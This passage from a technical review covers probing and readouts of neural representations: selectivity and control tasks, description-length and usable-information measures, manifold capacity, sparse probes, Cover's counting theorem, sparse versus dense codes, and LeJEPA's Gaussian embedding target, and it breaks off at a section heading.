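On real tags, the four probes are within 0.3 points of one another. On random tags they differ by almost 29 points, so the largest probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not help. At a rate of 0.4, the large probe's selectivity fell to 4.1. However, when the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, which suggests that some of ELMo's syntax isn't linearly readable.

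Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of words is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it to tag them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes the stronger view that high selectivity is a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang's baseline is a reason for more caution. They put an untrained context layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on that layer still had a selectivity of 20.6. A selectivity that high evidently doesn't require a network that has learned anything about context.

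*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also objects that accuracy on random tags depends partly on the representation, not only on the probe. Each random tag depends only on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random tags easy to learn. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, reached 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The linear probe's 71.2% in the table likewise partly reflects how easy it is to identify words from ELMo's representations.

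The control must also preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main analysis did better than this control.

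Description length corrects for the effort behind an accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a prediction at 0.5 costs one bit and a correct one at 0.99 costs about 0.014. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to charge for it:

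- The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first block, 0.1% of the data, has no probe to help it, so with 45 tags each label costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.
- The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. It costs fewer bits to send a weight whose exact value matters little.

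Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). But the real tags had shorter description lengths under both codes, at 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational code and 173 against 302 with the online code. The training method for the variational code also removes unneeded units. It cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

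The method is less decisive when the two networks are close. On seven language tasks, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose context layers had random weights, and ELMo usually had the shorter codes. But for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for the second layer was slightly shorter with random weights, at 54.3 kilobits against 56.8 for ELMo. The online code was shorter for ELMo, at 55 kilobits against 65.

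Usable information corrects something more basic, the idea that a representation contains a fixed amount of information whoever reads it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that a predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. The usable information is the difference between them. If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, which processing X cannot increase. If V is restricted, processing X can increase the usable information. For XOR with equally frequent inputs, the best linear classifier on x₁ and x₂ can only give each class probability ½, so the loss is one bit with or without the inputs, and the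 usable information is zero. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input raises it to one bit. A deep layer can therefore hold more linearly usable information about an image's class than the pixels it was computed from.

Usable information is measured with the best predictor in V, regardless of how many labels are needed to find it. Description length also depends on that number, so two representations with the same usable information can have different description lengths.

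### How many classes a boundary can separate

A probe tests a single labelling of the inputs, while manifold capacity measures how many classes a layer can keep apart under random labellings. Each class is a cloud of activation vectors, like the manifolds that DiCarlo and Cox described. Suppose a layer has N units and P such clouds, and we randomly give each whole cloud one of two labels. When P/N is small, a hyperplane (a flat boundary) that separates the two labels almost always exists, and above a critical value of P/N it almost never does. That critical value is the capacity, the largest number of class clouds per unit that a hyperplane can typically separate.

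If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer of 1,000 units can handle 2,000 classes. If each cloud consists of M unrelated points, the capacity is only 2/M. If the clouds extend without limit along D random directions, it is 1/(D + ½), so 1,000 units can handle about 49 classes at D = 20 and 25 at D = 40. Real clouds fall between these extremes, and their capacity depends largely on their radius and dimension. The radius is a cloud's spread relative to the size of its centre vector, and the dimension is the effective number of directions in which it spreads. Both depend mostly on the parts of the cloud closest to the boundary. Small clouds of low dimension are easier to separate, and capacity falls if the centres of different clouds are correlated.

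These quantities change layer by layer in networks trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, capacity rises mainly in the last layers. The mean dimension of the class clouds drops from more than 40 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, while the radius shrinks only from just above 1 to about 0.8. The correlations between cloud centres also fall. VGG-16, which is deeper and more accurate, reaches a higher capacity in its last layers, and ResNet-50 reaches a higher capacity still. In an untrained AlexNet, capacity stays about as low in every layer as when images are assigned to classes at random. Random layers, which helped so much on MNIST digits, give no comparable gain on photographs of objects.

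The steps inside a layer often have opposing effects. Rectifiers usually reduce the radius and the correlations but increase the dimension, as one would expect from an operation that makes activations sparser and spreads them over more directions. Pooling reduces the radius and dimension but usually increases the correlations. The net gain in capacity comes from trained combinations of these steps, so the zeros a rectifier introduces are not enough to explain it.

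### Readouts restricted to a few units

The linear readout itself can also be sparse, as in a k-sparse probe, which has at most k non-zero weights. Its score depends on the choice of axes, unlike an ordinary probe's, but sparser activations don't always score higher. When each XOR pattern has its own unit, the probe needs two units to recover the class. After the rotation that makes this code fully dense, it needs only one, because a single unit now carries the product of the two inputs.

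Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained k-sparse probes on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or whether it is computer code. They probed units just after the non-linear function, where the axes defined by individual units are not arbitrary.

Choosing the units is difficult because a layer of 1,000 units has about 8 trillion possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the units whose average activation differed most between text with the property and text without it. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those. For larger k, they repeatedly refitted the probe and dropped the units with the smallest weights. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision, the share of a probe's detections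 that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. Accuracy would be misleading for rare properties, because a probe that never detects a property present in 1% of the text is 99% accurate.

Restricting a linear readout to k units cannot improve its best fit to the training data. The more slowly the score falls as k shrinks, the more concentrated the property is in a few units. In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many properties spread over small groups of units, each of which also responded to unrelated phrases. Middle layers had single units that seemed dedicated to one property, such as French text. Properties were more concentrated in larger models on average, but some showed no change with model size. A unit that predicts a label with high precision but low recall may respond to something narrower than the label, such as French nouns rather than all French text.

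In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) applied the restriction to the readout that turns a network's last-layer activations into class scores. They kept the activations unchanged and trained a new readout to minimise prediction error plus λ[(1 − α)‖β‖²/2 + α Σ|βᵢ|], where β holds the weights. The second term in the brackets sets many weights to exactly zero. They standardised the activations first so that a unit's scale wouldn't determine whether its weights were set to zero. They fitted the readout for many values of λ and chose the sparsest fit whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

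The table gives test accuracy in percent, first using all of a readout's units and then using only the k units with the largest weights.

| Task | k | Dense readout | Sparse readout | Dense, top k only | Sparse, top k only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 72.24 | 58.46 | 69.78 |
| Places-10 (scenes) | 10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | 83.60 | 77.40 |
| Film review sentiment | 5 | 91.51 | 90.37 | 53.10 | 90.37 |
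| Insulting comments | 5 | 72.72 | 77.14 | 50.00 | 75.80 |

On ImageNet, using 20 to 30 units per class instead of 2,048 lowered accuracy by less than two points. A sparse readout lowered accuracy by almost six points on Places-10 but improved insult detection. Looking only at the largest weights of a dense readout can be badly misleading. For film reviews, the top five units did barely better than guessing, although the full readout was more than 90% accurate. On Places-10, however, the dense readout's top ten units did as well as all of them.

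Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour from its readout. They showed online workers visualisations of five randomly chosen units that the readout used for an unnamed class, along with the weights. The workers then picked which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse readout and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Five units are a reasonable sample of the 20 or 30 in the sparse readout but not of the 2,048 in the dense one, which probably explains much of the gap. This difference in size is also the practical argument for a sparse readout, since nobody can inspect 2,048 units for every class.

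Wong and colleagues used the same method to find a fault in a comment filter that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as toxic. The sparse readout showed that such words now made the filter more likely to rate a comment as harmless. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5.

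## Why sparse codes can be easier to read linearly, and when they generalize worse

Glorot and colleagues expected sparse representations to be easier to separate linearly because they have many dimensions. A counting theorem from the 1960s shows how much of that advantage comes from the number of dimensions alone. Later models of random layers show the benefits and drawbacks of the zeros themselves.

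### Counting the splits

There are 2ᴺ ways to give each of N points one of two labels. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and again in a better-known article of 1965, counted how many of these labelings a hyperplane through the origin can separate. For points in d dimensions the number is

S(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1.

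The points must be in general position, meaning any d of them are linearly independent. A constant term in the readout counts as one more dimension because it acts as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

For the four XOR points, two inputs and a constant give d = 3, so S = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings are linearly separable. The other two are XOR and its complement. Adding a fourth dimension, such as the product of the inputs, makes all 16 separable, since S = 2(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

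Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points according to a given labeling can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the labeling yields two new ones. Otherwise, every hyperplane that separates the old points this way puts the new point on the same side, and the labeling yields only one. Making a hyperplane pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(N, d−1) of the S(N, d) old labelings yield two, and S(N+1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d−1).

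A linear readout in the plane can produce 14 of the 16 possible labelings of the four XOR points. It can label (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) in all 8 ways, and in 6 of these it can put (1,1) in either class. In the other two, only one class is possible for (1,1). For example, a readout that puts (0,1) and (1,0) in class 1 and (0,0) in class 0 must also put (1,1) in class 1, whereas XOR puts it in class 0.

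Dividing S(N, d) by 2ᴺ gives the share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate. This share equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin. With d = 100, a hyperplane can separate almost every labeling of 150 points, exactly half the labelings of 200 points, and about 0.08% of those of 250. This drop around N = 2d is why the capacity is given as two points per unit.

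The formula does not depend on how many entries are zero. S(N, d) is also the maximum for d dimensions, since points that are not in general position allow fewer separable labelings. If the number of units stays the same, a sparser code therefore cannot have more separable labelings than a dense code in general position, and it can have fewer. For example, if each of 1,000 units fires independently with probability 0.001, no unit fires for about 37% of inputs, and no readout can tell those inputs apart.

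Separating the training inputs also doesn't guarantee correct predictions on new ones. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. If every separable labeling is equally likely, a new point is ambiguous with probability S(N, d−1)/S(N, d). With 5,000 training points, this is about 11% for d = 500, 25% for d = 1,000 and 98% for d = 2,500. Adding dimensions makes a labeling easier to fit but leaves the readout less constrained away from the training points. Cover acknowledged that his calculation is pessimistic for real data. It doesn't account for the tendency of points in one category to lie close together, or for training methods that place the boundary midway between the classes.

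### A random layer with a threshold

A network can add dimensions without learning anything. In the standard model, each unit of a wide layer computes a randomly weighted sum of the inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. If the sums follow a standard normal distribution, T determines the fraction f of units that are active: T = 0 gives f = 0.5, T = 1.28 gives f = 0.1, and T = 2.33 gives f = 0.01. Some versions instead keep the k largest sums and set the rest to zero.

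The threshold is essential because a linear map to a larger layer does not help classification, as Sompolinsky points out in *Sensory Representations in Deep Networks*, a lecture on such expansions. If 100 inputs feed 1,000 units without a threshold, the 1,000 activations still occupy only 100 dimensions.

With XOR inputs of −1 and +1, the position of the threshold matters, because no number of units with T = 0 makes XOR linearly readable. Reversing both signs of an input gives its opposite, and each unit fires for exactly one of the two, provided that no sum is exactly zero. A readout's totals for two opposite inputs therefore add up to the same number for every such pair. XOR puts opposite inputs in the same class, so to separate the classes, the readout would need both totals for one pair to be higher than both totals for the other, which would make the two sums differ. The units' codes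 are therefore not in general position, however wide the layer is.

Raising the threshold solves the problem. A unit with weights 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1 fires only for (+1,+1). Another with weights −1 and −1 and the same threshold fires only for (−1,−1), so the sum of their outputs identifies class 0. Sparser firing helps here because it produces units that respond to combinations of inputs. But this argument applies only to units with on-off outputs. A rectifier also passes on the size of the sum, so rectifier units can make XOR readable even with a threshold of zero.

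*Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta et al., 2020) proves a much more general result for random layers that keep only the k largest sums. If the layer is wide enough, a linear readout of its on-off code can approximate any continuous function of the input. The width needed may be very large, and the readout must still learn its weights from examples.

The added dimensions are also not all equally useful. In Sompolinsky's example of 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the thresholded code fills 1,000 dimensions, but its activation vectors vary more along about 100 directions than they would in a truly random code. A ridge probe makes less use of the lower-variance directions, whereas all directions count equally in Cover's theorem.

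### The trade-off in the share of active units

A readout often has to respond differently to similar inputs, such as the same stimulus in two contexts, but in the same way to noisy versions of one input. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied the conflict between these requirements in a model where a layer of units with random connections mixes two sources of information, such as stimulus and context, and a linear readout learns to classify the combinations. They found that the share of inputs to which a unit responds controls how well the readout meets each requirement.

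The normal distribution of the sums is enough to explain this. Suppose each input is a long vector of −1s and +1s, with half its entries from the stimulus and half from the context, and a random layer has 1,000 units. The table gives the average number of units that fire for an input, and how many of those also fire for each of two variants: a noisy copy with 10% of the entries flipped, and a related input with the same stimulus but an unrelated context.

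| Share active, f | Units active for the input | Also active for the noisy copy | Also active for the related input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 398 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 56 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

As f falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the share of active units that the related input has in common with the original falls from two thirds to 13% (last column). This improves discrimination, because a readout can change its answer for one input with less effect on the other. But the noisy copy's overlap with the original also falls, from 80% to 38%.

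As f falls, the overlap with the noisy copy shrinks more slowly than the overlap with the related input, so the two variants become easier to tell apart in relative terms. With unlimited units, this would favour a very sparse code. But a real layer has a limited number of units, and at f = 0.01, about 2% of noisy copies share no active unit with the original. At f = 0.001, about 77% share none, and nothing the readout learned from the original helps with those copies.

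The error therefore falls and then rises as the layer gets sparser. In all the cases that Barak and colleagues considered realistic, the error was lowest when f was close to 0.1. Sompolinsky reports a curve of the same general shape for classes made of noisy clusters. The error is high for very sparse codes, reaches a minimum, and then rises only slightly as the code becomes denser. Under these conditions, making a layer too sparse raises the error more than making it too dense.

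The best f depends on the task and on how the connections arise. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* uses the same kind of random layer but keeps replacing some units with new, randomly weighted ones. This turnover makes the readout much better at discriminating between sets of inputs, and the longer it continues, the sparser the best code becomes. A value such as 0.1, found in one model, is therefore not a target for networks in general.

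Biologists use the same trade-off to explain how flies recognise odors. The fly's mushroom body has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and only a few of them respond to any one odor. The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* argues that overlap between the responses to different odors is useful as well as harmful, because natural odors are mixtures that vary from one encounter to the next and a fly has to treat similar mixtures alike. The review also cites a model in which responses vary more between trials when fewer than 10% of the cells respond.

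### One unit per pattern

The code with one unit per pattern is the limiting case. A linear readout can produce any labeling of the four XOR patterns from it, but a weight learned from one pattern has no effect on the predictions for the others. If the training data contain only three of the patterns, a readout trained with a weight penalty leaves the fourth unit's weight at zero, so it predicts only its constant term for that pattern, regardless of the pattern's class.

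This also affects labels simpler than XOR. Suppose x₁ is an object's color, x₂ is its shape, and the label is the color. The training set contains both colors but only one shape. A readout of x₁ and x₂ learns a weight for color that also works for the other shape. A readout of the one-unit-per-pattern code learns nothing about the other shape, because each new combination activates a unit that was never active in training.

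*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* contrasts two model populations whose units can respond to color, shape and their XOR. If the units mix all three at random, the representation has many dimensions, and a readout can discriminate well but generalizes poorly. If the units respond only to what the current task needs, the representation has few dimensions, and a readout generalizes well but discriminates poorly.

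The one-unit-per-pattern code fails on unseen patterns because its codes for different patterns are perpendicular, not because they contain many zeros. A dense rotation of the code is just as uninformative about an unseen pattern, since a ridge readout makes the same predictions from both. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) makes the related point that sparse codes with several active units, unlike codes with one unit per item, can partially overlap, so what a readout learns about one item can carry over to items with similar codes. L0 does not measure whether a code has useful overlap, since two codes can each have ten active units per input even if one shares units between similar inputs and the other uses a separate set of ten for each input.

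### Noise in random expansions

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) studied classes that each consist of noisy inputs scattered around a center. They measured distance on a scale from 0, for identical vectors, to 1, for unrelated ones. Flipping 10% of the entries of a random vector of −1s and +1s moves it a distance of 0.2.

A random layer increases this distance. The calculation behind the table above gives a distance of 0.41 between the two codes at f = 0.5, 0.49 at f = 0.1 and 0.63 at f = 0.01. One of Sompolinsky's curves shows a similar increase, from 0.2 to about 0.6. Random weights separate the centers of different classes, but they are not chosen according to which differences are noise, so they also separate inputs from the same class. This result limits an older theory by the neuroscientist David Marr that the cerebellum expands its inputs to make them easier to separate. The theory works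 less well for noisy inputs than for clean ones.

The centers also overlap more than truly random codes would. On average the centers of different classes look unrelated, but some pairs move closer together because all the centers pass through the same small input layer. With random weights, sparser firing reduces this excess overlap but makes the noise worse.

Adding units keeps improving the readout when there is no noise, but with noise the error levels off well above zero. In Sompolinsky's comparison, this happened with several ways of training the readout. One reason is that at f = 0.1, about 44% of an input's active units switch off for a noisy copy, whether the layer has 1,000 units or a million (see the table). Adding units makes the overlap between the two sets of active units vary less around its average, but doesn't raise that average.

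### Learned connections

Babadi and Sompolinsky then replaced the random weights with weights that reflect how the inputs cluster. They assigned each cluster a random sparse pattern of active units. They then strengthened the connections to those units from inputs that are on at the cluster's center, and weakened the connections from inputs that are off. This rule is Hebbian, meaning that it changes a connection according to the joint activity of the units at its two ends. It requires the center of each cluster but not its label, so the same layer can serve many classification tasks.

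A rough calculation shows how sparsity can reduce noise. Suppose there are 200 clusters and 100 inputs of −1 or +1, and an input differs from its cluster's center in 10% of its entries. A unit assigned to that cluster receives a signal of 80, because 90 entries agree with the center and 10 disagree. The unit's other clusters add a random background. With f = 0.5, each unit is assigned to about 100 clusters, and the background's standard deviation is about 100, which is larger than the signal. With f = 0.05, each unit is assigned to about 10 clusters, and the standard deviation falls to 32. With f = 0.01 it falls to 14, so a threshold can separate assigned units from the rest fairly reliably, even though the input is noisy.

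At low f, these learned connections also remove almost all of the excess overlap between centers. The sparse code therefore suppresses noise most with learned weights, although it amplified noise most with random ones. In Sompolinsky's results, the readout error for small f is close to zero even at high noise levels, but it stops improving beyond a certain width. Representations with the same f can be very good or very bad, depending on whether the weights are learned or random.

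*A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (2021) gives another reason why sparse codes suit learning. A layer of threshold units can learn to map more input patterns to chosen target codes when those codes are sparser, and the size of the layer has little effect on this number. According to the paper, a larger layer has a different benefit: it has room to keep the target codes far apart. For example, in a layer of 1,000 units with 10 active at a time, at most 100 codes can avoid sharing any active unit. Doing the same for 1,000 codes would take 10,000 units.

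### Several layers

Noise that grows in one random layer grows further in the next. If each layer subtracts its average activity before passing its output on, a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.49, then 0.74, then 0.89 over three random layers with f = 0.1. After enough layers, a noisy copy is no closer to the original than an unrelated input is, so the readout does no better than chance. Sompolinsky describes this as a repeated map with fixed points at 0 and 1, in which any nonzero distance moves towards 1.

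With learned weights, both ends of the map are stable, and an unstable noise level separates them. Noise that starts below that level eventually shrinks to zero, even if the first layer increases it. Sompolinsky also found that a stack of such layers had lower error than a single infinitely wide layer trained by the same rule, but he did not claim that the stack would outperform every possible shallow network.

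In 2016 Kadmon and Sompolinsky developed this analysis in *Optimal Architectures in a Solvable Model of Deep Networks*. They derived equations that give each layer's state from the previous layer's, for clustered, noisy inputs and a simple learning rule. They found that the model networks have an optimal depth. Depth helps in these models because each layer's weights encode the clusters. With random weights, adding layers makes the noise worse.

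Connections within a layer can also reduce noise. In another of Sompolinsky's models, the random weights into the layer add noise, but learned connections among its units remove much of it by pulling the activations towards stored patterns over repeated steps. He describes this arrangement as good but not optimal.

### Trained networks

*Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* (Sinha and Tosh, 2026) showed that a simple linear function of a sparse code produced by random expansion can estimate how densely the data are spread around a point. This extends linear readout to a task without labels. The weights into the sparse layer are random, so the result doesn't describe what training does to them.

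Several assumptions behind the trade-off fail in a trained deep network. Its weights adapt to the data and usually to the labels, so they can suppress some differences between inputs and enlarge others. The value of f emerges from training and can differ between layers and inputs. In the models above, noise is equally likely to change any entry of an input, and each class is a round cloud of points. Images of a real object instead vary along a curved manifold, as DiCarlo and Cox described. Sompolinsky names this difference as the main gap between his model and real object recognition.

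*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) analyzes networks trained on artificial data with this sort of structure. Each class generates a few high-level features, each of those generates lower-level ones, and so on for L levels. At every level, m different combinations of lower-level features can stand for the same higher-level feature, like synonyms. Empty positions separate the informative ones, so small shifts do not change the class.

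A convolutional network trained on these data has a high test error until the number of training examples reaches a critical value, after which the error drops almost to zero. At the same point, the network stops reacting to small shifts and to exchanges of synonyms. The critical number grows as

(s₀ + 1)² · c · mᴸ,

where c is the number of classes and s₀ is the number of empty positions that accompany each informative one. For networks that do not reuse the same filters across the input, the first factor is (s₀ + 1)ᴸ, apart from a constant that depends on the architecture of the task. With four levels and one empty position per feature, that factor is 16 instead of 4. Unlike a random expansion, the trained network learns which differences to ignore, and so it can make classes easier to separate without spreading out the members of each class. The sparsity in this model belongs to the data,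 though, and the result does not imply that the network's activations are sparse.

The non-linear function partly determines whether training produces a sparse code. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) studies the codes that form in wide networks whose hidden layers are also trained. The code is sparse with rectifiers but redundant with sigmoidal units, whose output rises smoothly between two limits. In the redundant code, many units respond to the classes in the same way. In networks like these, f results from training, so it cannot be varied by itself as it can in a random layer. A correlation between sparsity and test accuracy across trained networks may therefore reflect other differences between them, such as the non-linear function or their learned features.

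## Whether linear probes are best served by dense Gaussian or sparse features

In joint-embedding self-supervised training, researchers can directly control the share of active units by adding a target distribution for the activations to the objective.

This kind of training needs no labels. It takes two views of each image, such as two random crops, and trains the network to give them similar output vectors, called embeddings. The network could do this trivially by giving every image the same embedding or by using only a few directions of the embedding space. Researchers call either outcome collapse. To prevent it, they add a loss term that keeps the embeddings spread out. SimCLR, for example, pushes the embeddings of different images apart, and VICReg penalizes units that barely vary or that correlate with one another.

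Balestriero and LeCun (2025) concluded in *LeJEPA* that the best distribution for embeddings when the later task is unknown is the isotropic Gaussian, in which all units are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Such a code is fully dense, since a normally distributed activation is almost never exactly zero. Kuang and colleagues, including both Balestriero and LeCun, later trained networks towards a sparse distribution instead.

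### LeJEPA's regularizer

Comparing two distributions directly is hard in hundreds of dimensions. LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, relies on a theorem that a distribution is a standard Gaussian exactly when its projection onto every direction is a standard normal. At each training step it

1. draws a few hundred random directions and projects a batch of embeddings onto each;
2. computes the average of e^(itx) over the projected values x, for several values of t, because this function of t determines a distribution completely;
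3. measures how far the result is from e^(−t²/2), the corresponding function for a standard normal;
4. averages the gap over all the directions.

The training loss is (1 − λ) times the mismatch between views plus λ times this average. With a large image network, a linear readout of the frozen features reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. This result shows that the method works, but not that the Gaussian shape is the reason.

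### Equal and unequal variances

The argument for linear probes depends on how a ridge penalty shrinks the signal along low-variance directions. A readout with penalty λ loses a fraction λ/(v + λ) of the signal along a direction with variance v. Suppose there are two directions with a total variance of 2, and the penalty is 0.1.

| Variances | Loss if the target lies along direction 1 | Loss if it lies along direction 2 | Average loss |
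|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| (1.9, 0.1) | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |

Balestriero and LeCun prove more generally that whenever the variances are unequal, a ridge readout recovers some target less well than it would with equal variances and the same total. Their proof uses a target along the weakest direction. The lemma doesn't establish how common such targets are, but the last column of the table shows that equal variances also give better recovery on average if both directions are equally likely to matter. This is because unequal variances reduce recovery along the weak direction much more than they improve it along the strong one.

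The size of the advantage depends on the penalty. At λ = 0.01, the loss is 1% in each direction with equal variances, and 0.5% and 9% with the unequal variances. Choosing the penalty on validation data can therefore recover some of the signal, although a smaller penalty also lets the probe fit more noise.

A second lemma covers a readout fitted without a penalty. Its weights vary between training samples by an amount proportional to the sum of 1/v, which is 2 for equal variances and 10.5 for (1.9, 0.1). Unequal variances don't affect the predictions, because without a penalty a larger weight fully compensates for a weaker activation, so the lemma matters only to someone who wants to interpret the weights.

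### Where the Gaussian shape matters

Balestriero and LeCun present the isotropic Gaussian as the unique optimum for both linear and non-linear probes. However, their two linear lemmas depend only on the covariance (the variances and correlations of the embeddings). The lemmas show that the variances should be equal, and any distribution with equal variances and no correlations satisfies them.

Balestriero and LeCun construct a two-dimensional distribution whose points form an X, with the second coordinate equal either to the first or to its negative. The coordinates are uncorrelated, and each is a standard normal. Rotating the X by 45 degrees turns it into a plus sign, where exactly one of the two units is non-zero for each input, so the X is a rotated sparse code. A ridge readout with a penalty of 0.1 loses 9% of any linear target from the X, the same as from a Gaussian. SIGReg nevertheless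 penalizes the X, and in a demonstration with 1,024 dimensions Balestriero and LeCun used it to push the points towards a Gaussian cloud.

For a linear probe, then, a sparse code with equal variances is no worse than a dense Gaussian one if the target is a linear function of both, which is a strong condition. The lemmas compare representations that contain the same linear functions, so we cannot use them to determine whether the label is one of those functions. For example, the XOR inputs, written as −1 and +1, are isotropic, but no linear readout recovers XOR from them.

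The Gaussian shape enters with nearest-neighbor probes. To label a new input, such a probe averages the labels of all the training inputs whose embeddings lie within a fixed radius. If the training points are denser on one side of the new point, that side supplies more of the labels and biases the average. For a small radius, and for tasks that depend equally on every direction, Balestriero and LeCun find that the part of the average squared bias that depends on the distribution is proportional to

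J(p) = ∫ ‖∇ log p(z)‖² p(z) dz,

where p is the density of the embeddings. J is large when the density changes steeply from place to place. Given the variances, J is never smaller than the sum of 1/v, and only a Gaussian reaches that minimum. In the example above, the minimum is 2 for equal variances and 10.5 for unequal ones, so the best choice is a Gaussian with equal variances. Balestriero and LeCun derive a bound with the same J for kernel probes, which give nearby points more weight than distant ones.

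Balestriero and LeCun assume a density with three bounded derivatives, so this result doesn't show that sparse codes are worse than dense ones. A code with exact zeros has no such density, because a nonzero share of the probability sits at a single value. Smoothing that spike slightly would make J very large, but the bias formula would then fail because it requires the density to change little within the radius.

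### When some tasks are likelier than others

Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, describe the isotropic Gaussian as "minimax-favorable", meaning that it limits the damage in the worst case. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that this claim holds only for the worst case over all later tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances.

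Besides the worst case, the argument relies on the nearest-neighbor result, which is an average over tasks. The objection applies here too, because the average assumes that tasks favor no direction. In the ridge example, the variances (1.9, 0.1) beat (1, 1) on average only if more than 91% of targets lie along the strong direction. A milder imbalance in the variances helps at a lower percentage. If 80% of targets lie along the first direction, the best variances are about (1.37, 0.63), and they reduce the average loss from 9.1% to 8.2%. If 80% of targets lie along the second direction instead, the same variances give an average loss of 12.3%. So the objection is correct in principle, but in this example knowing the tasks reduces the loss by less than guessing them wrongly increases it.

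Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026) derived a task-weighted version of the theory for nearest-neighbor and kernel probes in *MM-LeJEPA*. They replace the assumption that tasks favor no direction with a matrix W, which records how strongly tasks depend on each direction on average. The best distribution is still a Gaussian, but its variance along each principal direction of W is proportional to the square root of that direction's weight. If all the weights are equal, the result is LeJEPA's target.

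They apply this to a network with one embedding for sound and one for video. Some tasks use content found in both, such as a guitar that is seen and heard. Others use content found in only one, such as background speech or the color of a shirt. The resulting target distribution is isotropic within each embedding, and matching coordinates of the two have correlation ρ. The sum and difference of two matching coordinates, each divided by √2, have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, which are 1.8 and 0.2 at ρ = 0.8. By the ridge formula with a penalty of 0.1, a linear readout would lose 5% of a target along the sum and 33% of one along the difference.

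Bai and colleagues tested several values of ρ on VGGSound, a set of video clips in 309 classes. For this comparison, they used an attentive probe, which learns how to pool the features and is more flexible than a linear probe.

| Target correlation ρ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (LeJEPA's isotropic target) | 39.8 |
| 0.2 | 48.1 |
| 0.4 | 48.2 |
| 0.6 | 48.5 |
| 0.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |

The isotropic target (ρ = 0) clearly does worst, but the task-weighted theory may not be the main reason. Training pulls the embeddings of a clip's sounds and frames towards one shared embedding, which makes sound and video correlate, while the isotropic target requires them to be uncorrelated. Removing this conflict could account for much of the gain, most of which already appears at ρ = 0.2. The best value, ρ = 0.8, also fits the theory awkwardly, because the formula linking ρ to the tasks makes it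 optimal only if shared content accounts for about 98% of what tasks depend on, as measured by their average squared gradients. Bai and colleagues do not know this share in advance, and treat ρ as a setting to tune.

### How isotropic LeJEPA's features are

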